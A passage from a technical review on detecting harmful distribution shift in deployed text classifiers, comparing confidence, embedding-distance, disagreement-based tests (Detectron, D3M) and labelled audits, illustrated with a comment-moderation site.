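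Each dataset had one shift. For toxic comments, the labelled examples mentioned no demographic group, while the new comments mentioned at least one. For Amazon reviews, the new texts came from different reviewers. The team scored batches of 128 inputs and set each detector's threshold so that 5% of batches without a shift raised false alarms. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, a limit they derived from sampling noise, and benign otherwise. The table shows how often six of the detectors raised an alarm, averaged over the shifts of each type.

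| Signal | Text, harmful | Images, harmful | Tables, harmful | Text, benign | Images, benign | Tables, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shifts | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 98% | 87% | 22% | 37% | 66% |
| Energy score | 100% | 99% | 58% | 23% | 96% | 74% |
| Softmax outputs, one KS test per class | 61% | 93% | 91% | 25% | 36% | 62% |
| kNN distance | 100% | 76% | 100% | 22% | 100% | 95% |
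| Mahalanobis distance | 32% | 54% | 100% | 29% | 100% | 97% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91% | 92% | 100% | 34% | 46% | 100% |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of embeddings are as whole distributions.

Confidence detected harmful shifts about equally well on text and images. It did worse on tables, mainly because it raised many alarms about benign shifts. But these averages depend heavily on a few datasets. The benign image shift, in photographs of faces, lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and one of the benign table shifts, in calls by a Portuguese bank, lowered it by 4.4. If the limit for a benign shift had been a 4-point drop, both would have counted as harmful. Confidence detected the bank shift in every batch and the face shift in only 37%, so its detection rate would have been 91% on tables and 86% on images, reversing the original order.

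In another table, of incomes from the 1994 US census, men were the familiar group and women were the new one. TabPFN was 9 points more accurate on the women, yet the confidence signal raised an alarm on every batch. Nguyen and colleagues write that they adapted each signal's direction so that its AUROC would be at least 50%. If they chose the direction separately for each dataset, a rise in confidence could have caused these alarms, and a monitor that reacted only to falls might not have raised any.

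The evidence from text is even more limited. The only harmful text shift lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 84.4%. That shift probably also changed the class proportions, because toxic comments are more common among those that mention a demographic group. The rate of 22% on reviews is lower than the 37% on faces, but each rate varied between repetitions by more than this 15-point difference.

Older results also show no clear advantage for text. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published AUROCs for detecting foreign inputs by softmax confidence. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's original experiments, the AUROC was 94% for IMDB film reviews, 90%, 91% and 96% for three image datasets, and 97% for speech. Text is in the middle of this range, but the classifiers and the foreign inputs differed, so the order means little. The accuracy estimates of Garg and colleagues also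 show no clear advantage for text, since ATC's errors on text overlap with its errors on images.

A difference between kinds of data can also come more from the model than from the data. *iStructTab* (2026) describes a classifier that takes an image and a table together and gave near-maximal confidence to blank images and random noise. Small changes in the image had almost no effect on its logits, while small changes in the table moved them by about 0.13 per unit of change. A confidence monitor on this classifier would probably miss small changes in the images but could detect them in the tables. A different classifier design might reverse that.

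*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) offers a reason why tables might be harder. It argues that developers can often assume a more stable relation between inputs and labels for images and text than for tables, because a dog looks like a dog in any dataset. This assumption is less plausible for comments than for pictures of dogs, because slang and moderation rules change the correct labels. The paper also notes that many detectors need a neural network's internal vectors, which decision trees, some of the best models for tables, don't have. Teams using decision trees therefore have fewer signals to choose from for any kind of shift.

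### Rival signals on text

On the text datasets in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, confidence and the kNN distance both raised alarms on 100% of the harmful batches and 22% of the benign ones. Confidence had its clearest lead on images, but nearly all of that lead came from one dataset, a new collection of photographs made by the same procedure as CIFAR-10. On that dataset, confidence detected 96% of batches and the kNN distance detected 10%.

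The team's own method, CALD, did slightly better than confidence on text. It briefly retrains the last part of the classifier to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a labelled set from normal operation. If the new batch resembles the labelled set, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled set stays high. If the batch is different, the error can fall, which triggers an alarm. CALD detected every harmful text batch and raised an alarm on 8% of the benign ones. But the team chose its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which a deployed monitor would not have.

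Confidence has worked better for identifying individual wrong predictions. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) summarises careful evaluations that found elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones such as softmax confidence. This does not seem specific to text, although the same paper cites a comparison on medical images under shift where no single score was always best.

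Embedding signals have also worked on real text traffic. Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, studied an Amazon classifier that decides whether a sentence is about shopping. They split about three years of production data into months and measured the MMD between BERT embeddings of each month's sentences and those of the development data. The MMD correlated with the classifier's loss (0.77) and AUROC (−0.65), so months with more drift tended to have worse predictions. But both drift and loss grew over the three years, and any two quantities that grow together will correlate. They did not test confidence, which might have done as well or better.

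MMD also rose when Khaki and colleagues simulated changes in the proportions of two classes in news articles and Yelp reviews. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, the kNN distance missed such changes because it scores each text separately, whereas MMD compares the embeddings as a whole. So the choice of embedding signal can matter as much as the choice between embeddings and confidence.

Some competing methods may look weak on text because they were designed for images. *Trust The Typical* adapted most of its detectors from computer vision, for example by replacing ordinary distances with cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues left out one step of a well-known image method, a small change to the pixels that makes foreign images easier to recognise, because it cannot be applied directly to words. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) argues that many text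 detectors use only the encoder's last layer, which is not always the best choice. A comparison with one poorly chosen layer is therefore weak evidence about embeddings in general. The paper also argues that softmax scores reflect only a very narrow part of the model's behaviour.

### Does pretraining explain an advantage?

Most text classifiers built since 2018 start from a language model pretrained on a large collection of general text. The features it learned may still work when the domain changes. If so, the classifier would stay accurate and confident on harmless changes, and a monitor would raise fewer unnecessary alarms.

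Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained language models with older classifiers in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. To test detection, they trained each model on SST-2 film reviews and used softmax confidence to pick out texts from five other collections, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The table shows the average AUROC, the share of SST-2 reviews that a monitor would wrongly flag to catch 95% of the texts from other collections, and the change in accuracy when the SST-2 classifier judged longer reviews from IMDB.

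| Classifier | AUROC | Film reviews flagged | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 54.2% | 88.4% | −6.8 points |
| LSTM with word2vec | 49.3% | 92.2% | −9.5 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 72.5% | 63.1% | −3.8 |
| DistilBERT | 83.1% | 42.5% | – |
| BERT-base | 88.1% | 33.0% | −4.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.7% | 43.0% | −2.8 |

The LSTM is a recurrent network, and word2vec and GloVe are sets of ready-made word vectors. All six classifiers were trained on the same reviews and tested on the same foreign texts, but their AUROC ranged from chance level to almost 89%, so confidence isn't a good signal just because the input is text. The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the difference, because GloVe used about 840 billion tokens and BERT about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data and the way models like BERT learn from unlabelled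 text may matter, but they don't establish the cause.

Pretraining also helps image classifiers. In one result collected in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, pretraining raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC for confidence from 77.6% to 83.8%. Pretraining may explain why modern text classifiers do better than older ones, but it gives text an advantage only over images or tables whose classifiers aren't pretrained. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, which used pretrained encoders for both text and images, confidence did about equally well on the two.

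The features do not transfer well to every new domain. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points when it was trained on IMDB reviews and tested on SST-2 reviews, compared with 26.3 points for the LSTM. But on a sentence-similarity task, its correlation with human ratings fell from 91.3% on headlines to 75.5% on longer news sentences. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than the older ones.

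An image caption usually has no correct sentiment label, so a high AUROC on the detection test shows that confidence falls on texts the classifier should not be judging. The test does not measure whether confidence also falls when the classifier gets ordinary reviews wrong.

### Are fine-tuned text classifiers better calibrated?

If confidence still matched accuracy after a shift, average confidence would fall by as much as accuracy. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested this on three tasks. They avoided sentiment, a common choice for such studies, because they wanted shifts that lower accuracy substantially. Their tasks were natural language inference, using SNLI and MNLI; recognising paraphrases, using questions from Quora and pairs of tweets; and picking the most plausible of four continuations, using SWAG and HellaSWAG, which exploits statistical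 biases in pretrained models.

The table compares RoBERTa with ESIM, an older network without such pretraining. Each cell gives the value on the training domain, then on the new domain.

| Shift | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa calibration error | ESIM calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | 91.2%, 78.8% | 1.9, 3.6 points | 1.3, 12.8 points |
| Quora to Twitter | 91.1%, 86.7% | 2.3, 9.6 | 3.7, 8.4 |
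| SWAG to HellaSWAG | 82.5%, 41.7% | 1.8, 11.9 | 7.0, 19.6 |

RoBERTa was well calibrated on all three training domains, and temperature scaling brought its calibration error there below 1 point. Under shift, its error stayed small on MNLI but rose to nearly 12 points on HellaSWAG, and on Twitter it was higher than the older network's.

The Twitter result also shows how a confidence monitor can fail. If RoBERTa was overconfident at every level on both sets, its average confidence rose from 93.4% to 96.3% while its accuracy fell by 4.4 points. This is plausible because the best temperature was above 1 on both sets. Under this assumption, DoC would have estimated accuracy at 93.9%, about 7 points too high. On HellaSWAG, the same assumption implies that average confidence fell by about 31 points. That drop would certainly have triggered an alarm, but accuracy fell by 41 points, so DoC would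 still have overestimated accuracy by about 10 points.

How a classifier is trained can change its calibration even when the texts stay the same. Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct label 90% of the probability instead of all of it. RoBERTa's calibration error rose from 1.8 to 8.8 points on SWAG, the familiar dataset, so a team that chose a method by its results on familiar texts would have rejected label smoothing. On HellaSWAG, the error fell from 11.9 to 2.1 points.

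Later work further qualifies the good results. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained models gave more reliable predictions than larger ones. It also describes evidence that classifiers that rely on keywords can be overconfident on foreign texts containing those keywords. In Saeed and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the fine-tuned Qwen model still had a calibration error of almost 17 points on financial tweets. Some newer image classifiers are also well calibrated.

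Calibration also matters less for detecting a shift than for estimating its harm. With two classes, applying the same temperature to the reference and new scores does not change a KS test's result, because the test uses only the order of the scores. So good calibration on familiar text cannot explain why a KS monitor on a two-class text classifier would detect more shifts.

### What the output layer discards

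Because a classifier's last layer can ignore topic and style, as described earlier, confidence could be more selective than signals based on the input. Nguyen and colleagues explain why with a simple identity. Let $M$ be the set of all pairs of text and correct label that the classifier gets wrong. The loss of accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(M) - P_{\text{old}}(M)$$

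where $P(M)$ is the share of such pairs in the old or new data. Suppose recipe comments give way to comments about gardening, and the classifier handles both equally well. The embeddings change a great deal, but the share of wrong predictions, and so the accuracy, stays the same. A detector that responds to every change in the embeddings will raise an alarm anyway.

*DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM tool that does respond to such changes. It learns what the embeddings of the training texts look like and flags texts whose embeddings do not fit. Trained on IMDB reviews, the version with the best combination of speed and accuracy distinguished them from Yelp reviews with 99.1% accuracy. Yet in the experiments by Arora and colleagues described earlier, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on Yelp. An operator who monitored the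 embeddings would have received warnings about almost every Yelp review, even though the shift barely affected the classifier's accuracy.

This supports the explanation, but the same happens with tables and images. Nguyen and colleagues' kNN distance raised an alarm on 95% of the benign batches of tabular data, while confidence did so on 66%. Rabanser and colleagues found that softmax outputs detected more shifts in images than raw pixels did. On the Amazon reviews, confidence and the kNN distance raised false alarms equally often. So the last layer can make confidence more selective, but there is little evidence that it does so more on text than on images or tables.

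Discarding information can also hide drift. The last layer keeps what was useful for the labels in training, so an input that needs some other feature may look ordinary in that layer's output. The embedding signals in Khaki and colleagues' Amazon study could reflect new patterns in the sentences whether or not the classifier used them, which may be why they tracked the classifier's decline over three years.

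### Benchmarks that keep the same labels

Many text benchmarks keep the same two or three labels and change only the source of the texts. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is tested on restaurant reviews, but still chooses between positive and negative. If the new reviews express opinions less clearly, their logits will be closer together and confidence will fall along with accuracy.

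This only holds if the new texts contain weaker evidence for their labels, which moves them towards the decision boundary. If the evidence reverses, as when a word changes meaning, the classifier can be just as confident in the wrong label.

Drift in text doesn't always lower a classifier's confidence. RoBERTa's confidence probably fell sharply on HellaSWAG but probably rose on the Twitter pairs, which had the same two labels as the Quora questions. A classifier was also confident and wrong on the HANS sentence pairs described earlier, and Sahoo and colleagues' simulated updates pushed many comments across the decision boundary rather than towards it.

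Confidence can be very misleading when the question put to a classifier does not match the meaning of the labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a model called Jev as a detector of AI failures described in text, such as deception. Confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 84.6% for jailbreaks and 80.7% for deception, but only 35.5% for social bias. None of the 10% of social-bias decisions with the highest confidence were correct. The model was given a general question that did not describe what the social-bias labels meant, so its confidence probably applied to a different question.

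Some image benchmarks also keep the same labels. The four harmful image shifts in Nguyen and colleagues' study did, and confidence detected at least 96% of batches on each. BERT's confidence was also a good signal on text without valid sentiment labels, namely newsgroup posts and captions. Confidence works well when the labels stay the same, but this doesn't explain a difference between text and other data.

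These signals can still appear to work better on text if the chosen texts include few shifts that would fool the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on Yelp reviews of restaurants serving one cuisine and tested them on reviews of another. The accuracy of their pretrained models changed by between −2.8 and +2.6 points. The change for a convolutional network with word2vec was similar, between −2.6 and +0.8 points, so the stability came at least as much from an easy shift as from pretraining. If a confidence monitor raises no alarm on such data, that is weak evidence that it works, because it had little chance to miss a harmful change.

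The choice of dataset can matter more than the kind of data, even among film reviews. In 2016, before BERT existed, confidence had an AUROC of 94% for the IMDB classifier. For the older models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on SST-2, its AUROC averaged between 49% and 73%. This gap of at least 21 points is far larger than the differences between text, images and speech in the 2016 results, though different out-of-distribution texts and model designs probably contributed to it.

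### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In existing comparisons, the kind of data, the task, the model and the shift all change at once. A better experiment would use the same items in several forms, such as the photograph, written description and table of attributes that an online marketplace has for each item. Researchers could train one classifier on each form to sort the items into the same categories, then apply the same shift to all three forms.

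The researchers would need at least two kinds of harmful shift. One would weaken the evidence by shortening the descriptions, blurring the photographs and deleting attributes from the table. The other would make a familiar cue misleading. If a brand sold mostly shoes in the training data and now sells mostly bags, the brand name in the description, the logo in the photograph and the entry in the table would all point to the wrong category. A change of season could be a harmless shift if it altered the items without lowering accuracy. The researchers would adjust the harmful shifts until each classifier lost the same amount of accuracy, such as 10 points, and set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate.

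They could then train each classifier with and without pretraining, and compare confidence with embedding signals before and after fine-tuning. The explanations predict different results:

- If pretraining is responsible, text should lose its advantage when its classifier has no pretraining or when the other classifiers have it too.
- If better calibration is responsible, text should have smaller errors in estimated accuracy, but not necessarily a higher detection rate.
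- If the output layer is responsible, confidence should raise fewer alarms than embedding distances about the change of season, especially after fine-tuning.
- If the choice of benchmarks is responsible, confidence should detect the weakened evidence and miss the misleading brand in all three forms.

If the signals still worked better on text when pretraining, losses and shifts were the same, that would be evidence for the original claim. Detecting this advantage would require many shifts, because hundreds of batches from one shift mostly repeat the same measurement. Even with 20 independent shifts for each type of data and a true detection rate of 80%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

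## How can a team tell whether accuracy has really fallen?

A team can't tell from a monitor's alarm, or the lack of one, whether accuracy has fallen. On the comment site, a false alarm may lead to needless retraining, and a missed failure can leave insults on display for weeks.

When harmful shifts are rare, even a fairly good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in 5 weeks out of 100, and the monitor detects 90% of these shifts but also raises an alarm in 20% of the other weeks. Over the 100 weeks, the team can expect 4.5 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

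The site can use a test designed to respond only to changes that reduce accuracy. It can also pay people to label a few hundred comments, which costs more but measures accuracy directly.

### How large a loss counts as harm?

In their study of models for tables, Nguyen and colleagues derived the 4.8-point limit between benign and harmful shifts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray by chance. For the difference between two accuracies, each measured on $N$ inputs, the inequality gives

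$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 1{,}280$, the limit is 4.8 points.

"Benign" in that study therefore means a loss too small to distinguish from noise with 1,280 inputs. With ten times as many inputs, the limit would have been 1.5 points, and four of the seven benign shifts would have counted as harmful. The comment site should instead base its limit on the harm errors do. At 5,000 comments a day, a loss of 4 points means 200 more wrong decisions daily.

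The study also shows that the results of a test for harmful shifts can vary greatly with the model. With TabPFN, CALD, the study's own method, flagged only 19% of batches in a harmful shift between hospitals, but every batch in a benign shift in credit data. With TabICL, it flagged every batch in the hospital shift and 24% in the credit shift. Both models are for tables, so these rates may not carry over to an ordinary text classifier.

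### Models trained to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a test called Detectron, which checks whether the training data determine how to classify the new inputs. They don't if another model can fit the training data as well as the deployed model does and still give the new inputs different labels.

For a batch of new comments, the test works as follows:

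1. Train a copy of the classifier to keep giving the correct labels on the training comments, but to contradict the deployed classifier on the new ones.
2. Remove the new comments on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy to contradict the classifier on the rest. Stop after five copies.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagreed.
4. Compare this share with the shares from 100 batches of ordinary comments that the classifier did not see in training. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the 95th percentile.

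To make a copy disagree, the training adds a loss for each new comment $x$. If $f(x)$ is the deployed classifier's label, $K$ the number of classes and $p_c$ the copy's probability for class $c$, the loss is

$$\tilde{\ell}(x) = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log p_c$$

With two classes, this is the ordinary loss with the label flipped. Each new comment has weight $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the size of the batch. With 50 new comments, disagreeing on all of them counts 50/51 as much as classifying one training comment correctly, so the training data take priority.

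If the new comments resemble the old ones, flipping their labels conflicts with the training labels, so the copies disagree on only a few. If the copies train for too long, though, they learn to disagree on every comment in both kinds of batch.

The test takes a lot of compute. Calibration can take up to 500 short training runs, and each new batch can take up to five more. A site might accept this for a small language model but is unlikely to for a classifier with 8 billion parameters. It would also have to keep the training data available, which privacy rules may forbid.

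### Comparing disagreement with its normal level

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that avoids the repeated training. The classifier's last layer outputs a bell curve for each logit instead of a single number, so the classifier can draw many plausible sets of logits for the same comment.

To calibrate the monitor, D3M takes a batch of $m$ ordinary comments kept out of training. It draws a set of logits for each comment, divides them by a temperature, applies the softmax and picks a label at random according to the resulting probabilities. It then counts how often these labels differ from the classifier's normal predictions. After repeating this $R$ times, it keeps the largest disagreement rate:

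$$\phi = \max_{r \le R}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{(r)} \neq \bar{y}_i\bigr]$$

Here $\bar{y}_i$ is the normal prediction for comment $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(r)}$ is the label drawn in repetition $r$. Computing $\phi$ on many ordinary batches gives a range of normal values. In deployment, D3M computes $\phi$ for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds a high percentile of that range. For example, if 95% of ordinary batches have a $\phi$ of at most 9%, a batch with 14% would trigger an alarm.

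This procedure needs no labels and no further training after deployment. But D3M is more closely related to a confidence monitor than it may seem. It draws the logits separately for each comment, so the chance that a drawn label differs from the prediction is

$$\Pr(\hat{y}_i \neq \bar{y}_i) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\text{softmax}(z/T)_{\bar{y}_i}\bigr]$$

where $z$ is a drawn set of logits and $T$ the temperature. This is one minus the comment's confidence, softened by the temperature and by uncertainty about the logits. If that softened confidence stays high while the classifier becomes wrong, $\phi$ will not rise.

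The table shows detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes and the heart-disease data contain patient records, both from different hospitals. All three shifts lower accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, one KS test per class | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
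| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy of the copies' average prediction | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

Both methods detected far more of the small batches than the softmax outputs did on the two image sets. The comparison favours D3M over Detectron, because D3M was allowed false alarms in 10% of batches, while the figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained with an allowance of 5%. D3M's detection rate was also unstable on the heart-disease data, with a standard deviation of 19 to 33 points between runs.

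All three shifts are harmful, so these results don't measure false alarms over harmless ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested for such false alarms on hospital records, with a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years, in which its performance hardly fell. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while several monitors that measure distances between distributions raised many. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of older patients to the new data. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change.

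Neither Detectron nor D3M was tested on text. On their project page, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues suggest using a language model such as BERT for the embeddings in a text classifier. They also say D3M does not work for a language model that classifies texts from a prompt, because such a model lacks the special last layer.

### When all the models make the same error

If two models give a comment different labels, at least one of them is wrong. For a deployed classifier $f$, another model $h$ and the correct label $y$, it follows that

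$$\Pr(f \neq h) \;\le\; \Pr(f \neq y) + \Pr(h \neq y)$$

If the classifier and a second model disagree on 20% of comments, their error rates add up to at least 20%. But the second model could be making all of those errors, especially if it was trained to disagree. If the two models never disagree, their error rates can be anything from 0% to 100%, because they may make the same errors.

This happens with the harmless nickname that became a slur. Every comment in the training data that contains the nickname is labelled "non-toxic", so every model that fits those data will tend to label new comments containing it "non-toxic" too. Detectron makes this worse because it requires its copies to keep the old labels. Disagreement works better where the training data don't determine the answer. For example, comparing the earlier 100 copies of BERT could have exposed some of their errors, because they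 generalised so differently.

Both papers therefore limit their claims to covariate shift. Disagreement can fail as a signal even under covariate shift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues describe a case in which the alternative models that fit the old data disagree with the classifier at least as much on old inputs as on new ones. An idealised version of D3M then detects the harmful shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many inputs it receives. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues recommend training a more accurate classifier, so that models that fit the old data can disagree with it less on that data.

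### What a random sample of labels can show

Labels avoid these problems because they show directly how often the classifier is wrong. To estimate an accuracy near $p$ to within $d$ at 95% confidence, a team needs a random sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

comments. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 385. The number doesn't depend on whether the site receives 5,000 comments a week or 5 million, as long as the sample is a small part of them. A margin of 1 point would take about 3,460 labels.

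If a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a team that knows the original 90% precisely has about an 86% chance of detecting the fall with 385 labels, using a single test at the 5% level. If the team instead compares 385 labels from before the fall with 385 from after, the chance is only about 56%, because both estimates contain noise.

The sample has to be random, because labeling only the comments with the lowest confidence misses confident errors, even though those comments contain more errors. In the nickname example, a team that labeled the 100 least certain of the 1,000 comments would find 60 correct decisions in both spring and autumn, although overall accuracy fell by 19 points. A random sample of 385 would contain about 352 correct decisions in spring and 279 in autumn.

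Users' reports and appeals are not random samples either. Readers report insults that the classifier missed, but they rarely report comments it handled correctly.

A team can still label uncertain comments more often if it knows each comment's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It could label all 100 uncertain comments and a random 300 of the other 900, then count each of those 300 three times. In autumn, it would expect to find 40 errors among the uncertain comments and about 78 among the 300, for an estimated total of 40 + 3 × 78 = 274, close to the true total of 275.

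The people who label the sample must also apply the current rules. If they copy last year's decisions for similar comments, the audit will miss concept drift. Disagreements between labelers add noise, so it helps to have a second person label some of the comments.

### Tracking errors as labels arrive

A site that audits every week faces the problem of repeated tests again. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve it with bounds that hold at all times together. They first use labelled data from normal operation to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the normal error rate. As new labels arrive, they update a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when

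$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in errors that the team will tolerate. If the average error rate never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, no matter how often the team checks. This guarantee makes no assumption about the kind of shift, though the labelled inputs have to be representative.

In their simulation, 1,000 labelled examples put $U$ about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With the same margin, a site with a normal error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points would get an alarm only once $L_t$ exceeded 17.5%. Keeping false alarms rare therefore slows detection. If the true error rate rose to 20%, even an ordinary confidence interval would need nearly 1,000 labels to exclude 17.5%, and bounds that hold at all times need more.

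Averaging over the whole period since deployment slows the response further. If the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, the average passes 15% only after another 100 days. To respond faster, the site could start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, false alarms come at least 100 days apart on average.

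Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data and on distorted images. One test used a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions shown, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful. This distortion is arguably the mildest to a human eye, so how different the inputs look is a poor guide to harm.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a classifier as safe only while an upper bound on its current error rate, calculated from a random sample of recent inputs, is below a limit. Suppose the comment site sets its limit at 15% and finds 56 errors in 400 labels, an error rate of 14% with a simple interval of 10.6% to 17.4%. This rule, which requires proof of safety, would raise an alarm because the upper end of the interval is above 15%, whereas a rule that required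 proof of harm would not, because the lower end is below 15%. Requiring proof of safety suits a classifier whose errors are dangerous, provided that people can take over its decisions in the meantime.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed. A second model, such as a large language model, labels many comments, and a small sample with human labels corrects its errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this with the bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas. With $N$ unlabelled comments and $n$ labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

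$$\widehat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{e}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(e_i - \eta\,\tilde{e}_i\bigr)$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the classifier's decision on comment $i$ differs from the human label and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{e}_i$ is defined the same way with the second model's label in place of the human label. The factor $\eta$ sets how much weight the second model's labels get.

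Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the second model's labels differ from the classifier's on 12% of 10,000 unlabelled comments. In a random sample of 400 comments labelled by moderators, the second model's labels differ from the classifier's on 11% and the moderators' labels differ from the classifier's on 14%. The second model therefore understates the error rate by 3 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (14 − 11) = 15%.

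If the second model agrees with the moderators on 380 of the 400 comments about whether the classifier was right, the margin of error is about 2.3 points. With the 400 labels alone, it would be 3.4 points, and reaching 2.3 would take about 900 labels. The estimate remains correct on average even if the second model is poor, because the labelled sample measures the model's bias, but a poor model can make the estimate noisier. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust $\eta$ over time, using only earlier data so that the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

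The second model can be the deployed classifier itself, but its labels don't help if the team measures plain accuracy. They always match the classifier's predictions, so every $\tilde{e}_i$ is zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels. The site could instead set $\tilde{e}_i$ to one minus the classifier's confidence. In the nickname example, this gives an average error rate of 8.5%, while the rate in a random labelled sample would be about 27.5%. The correction adds the 19-point difference, so the estimate is right on average even though confidence didn't change.

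Zhang and colleagues tested their method on image classification, language-model outputs and telecommunications signals, and report that it detected harm sooner than methods that use only labels or only unlabelled data. They add that methods without labels can guarantee a low false-alarm rate only by assuming that the deployed model is calibrated in a certain way, and that this assumption is hard to verify.

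### A monitoring design for the comment site

The comment site can combine easily computed signals on every comment with a small number of labels. The table lists six parts of such a design.

| Part | Failures it can detect | Failures it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and toxic probability | Comments with weaker or less familiar evidence | Confident errors | Almost none, since the scores exist already |
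| Histogram of predicted classes | Changes in the share of toxic comments | Errors that leave the counts unchanged | Almost none |
| Embedding test | New topics and styles | New rules for familiar comments | A second model, and false alarms |
| Separate windows for groups | Losses in a small community | Confident errors in that community | Identifying the groups, and running more tests |
| Random labelled audit | Any large enough loss of accuracy | Small losses, and losses in small groups | Moderators' time |
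| Recheck after model updates | Harm done by the new version | Changes in the comments | A stored set of labelled comments |

In the Qwen experiments described earlier, counting the predicted labels revealed the changes in class proportions that confidence did not show, which supports using the first two parts together. Both signals need thresholds set on past traffic.

For the embedding test, the site should use a pretrained model rather than the fine-tuned classifier, because Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes new domains harder to detect. To save computation, the site could embed a random tenth of its comments. Harmless changes also affect embeddings, so if this test raises an alarm, the site should label more comments rather than retrain immediately.

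Separate windows are useful for groups such as the video-game section or comments that mention a religion, mainly because a change in a small group barely moves the scores of the whole stream. The extra tests need the Bonferroni correction. The audit can also miss changes in small groups, because a random sample of 385 comments contains only about 12 from a group with 3% of the traffic. The site should therefore label more comments from such groups. A hundred labels from one group would estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about 6 points. When the site calculates overall accuracy, it then has to weight each group by its share of the traffic.

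The labelled audit has the strongest support, since it rests on sampling theory and works for every kind of shift. The site could draw 55 comments a day (385 a week) at random from both the hidden and the visible ones. Labelling them at 30 seconds each would take a little over three hours a week. Moderators should label these comments first, because if the verdicts took three weeks, as they did at the outset, the audit would measure the classifier's accuracy three weeks ago.

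The site must continue the audit even when the other signals show no drift, because confident errors don't trigger an alarm. When a signal raises an alarm, the site can label several hundred extra comments drawn at random from the affected period or group. If the labels show no loss of accuracy, it can keep the classifier and update the reference window. If they show a loss, it can send more comments to moderators while it retrains the classifier or returns to an earlier version.

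Lamaakal and colleagues tested a similar combination of an embedding test, entropy, calibration and a labelled sample. They report almost no periods of unsafe operation, at moderate cost. Their tests used images and simulated data, so they provide only indirect evidence that the whole design works on text.

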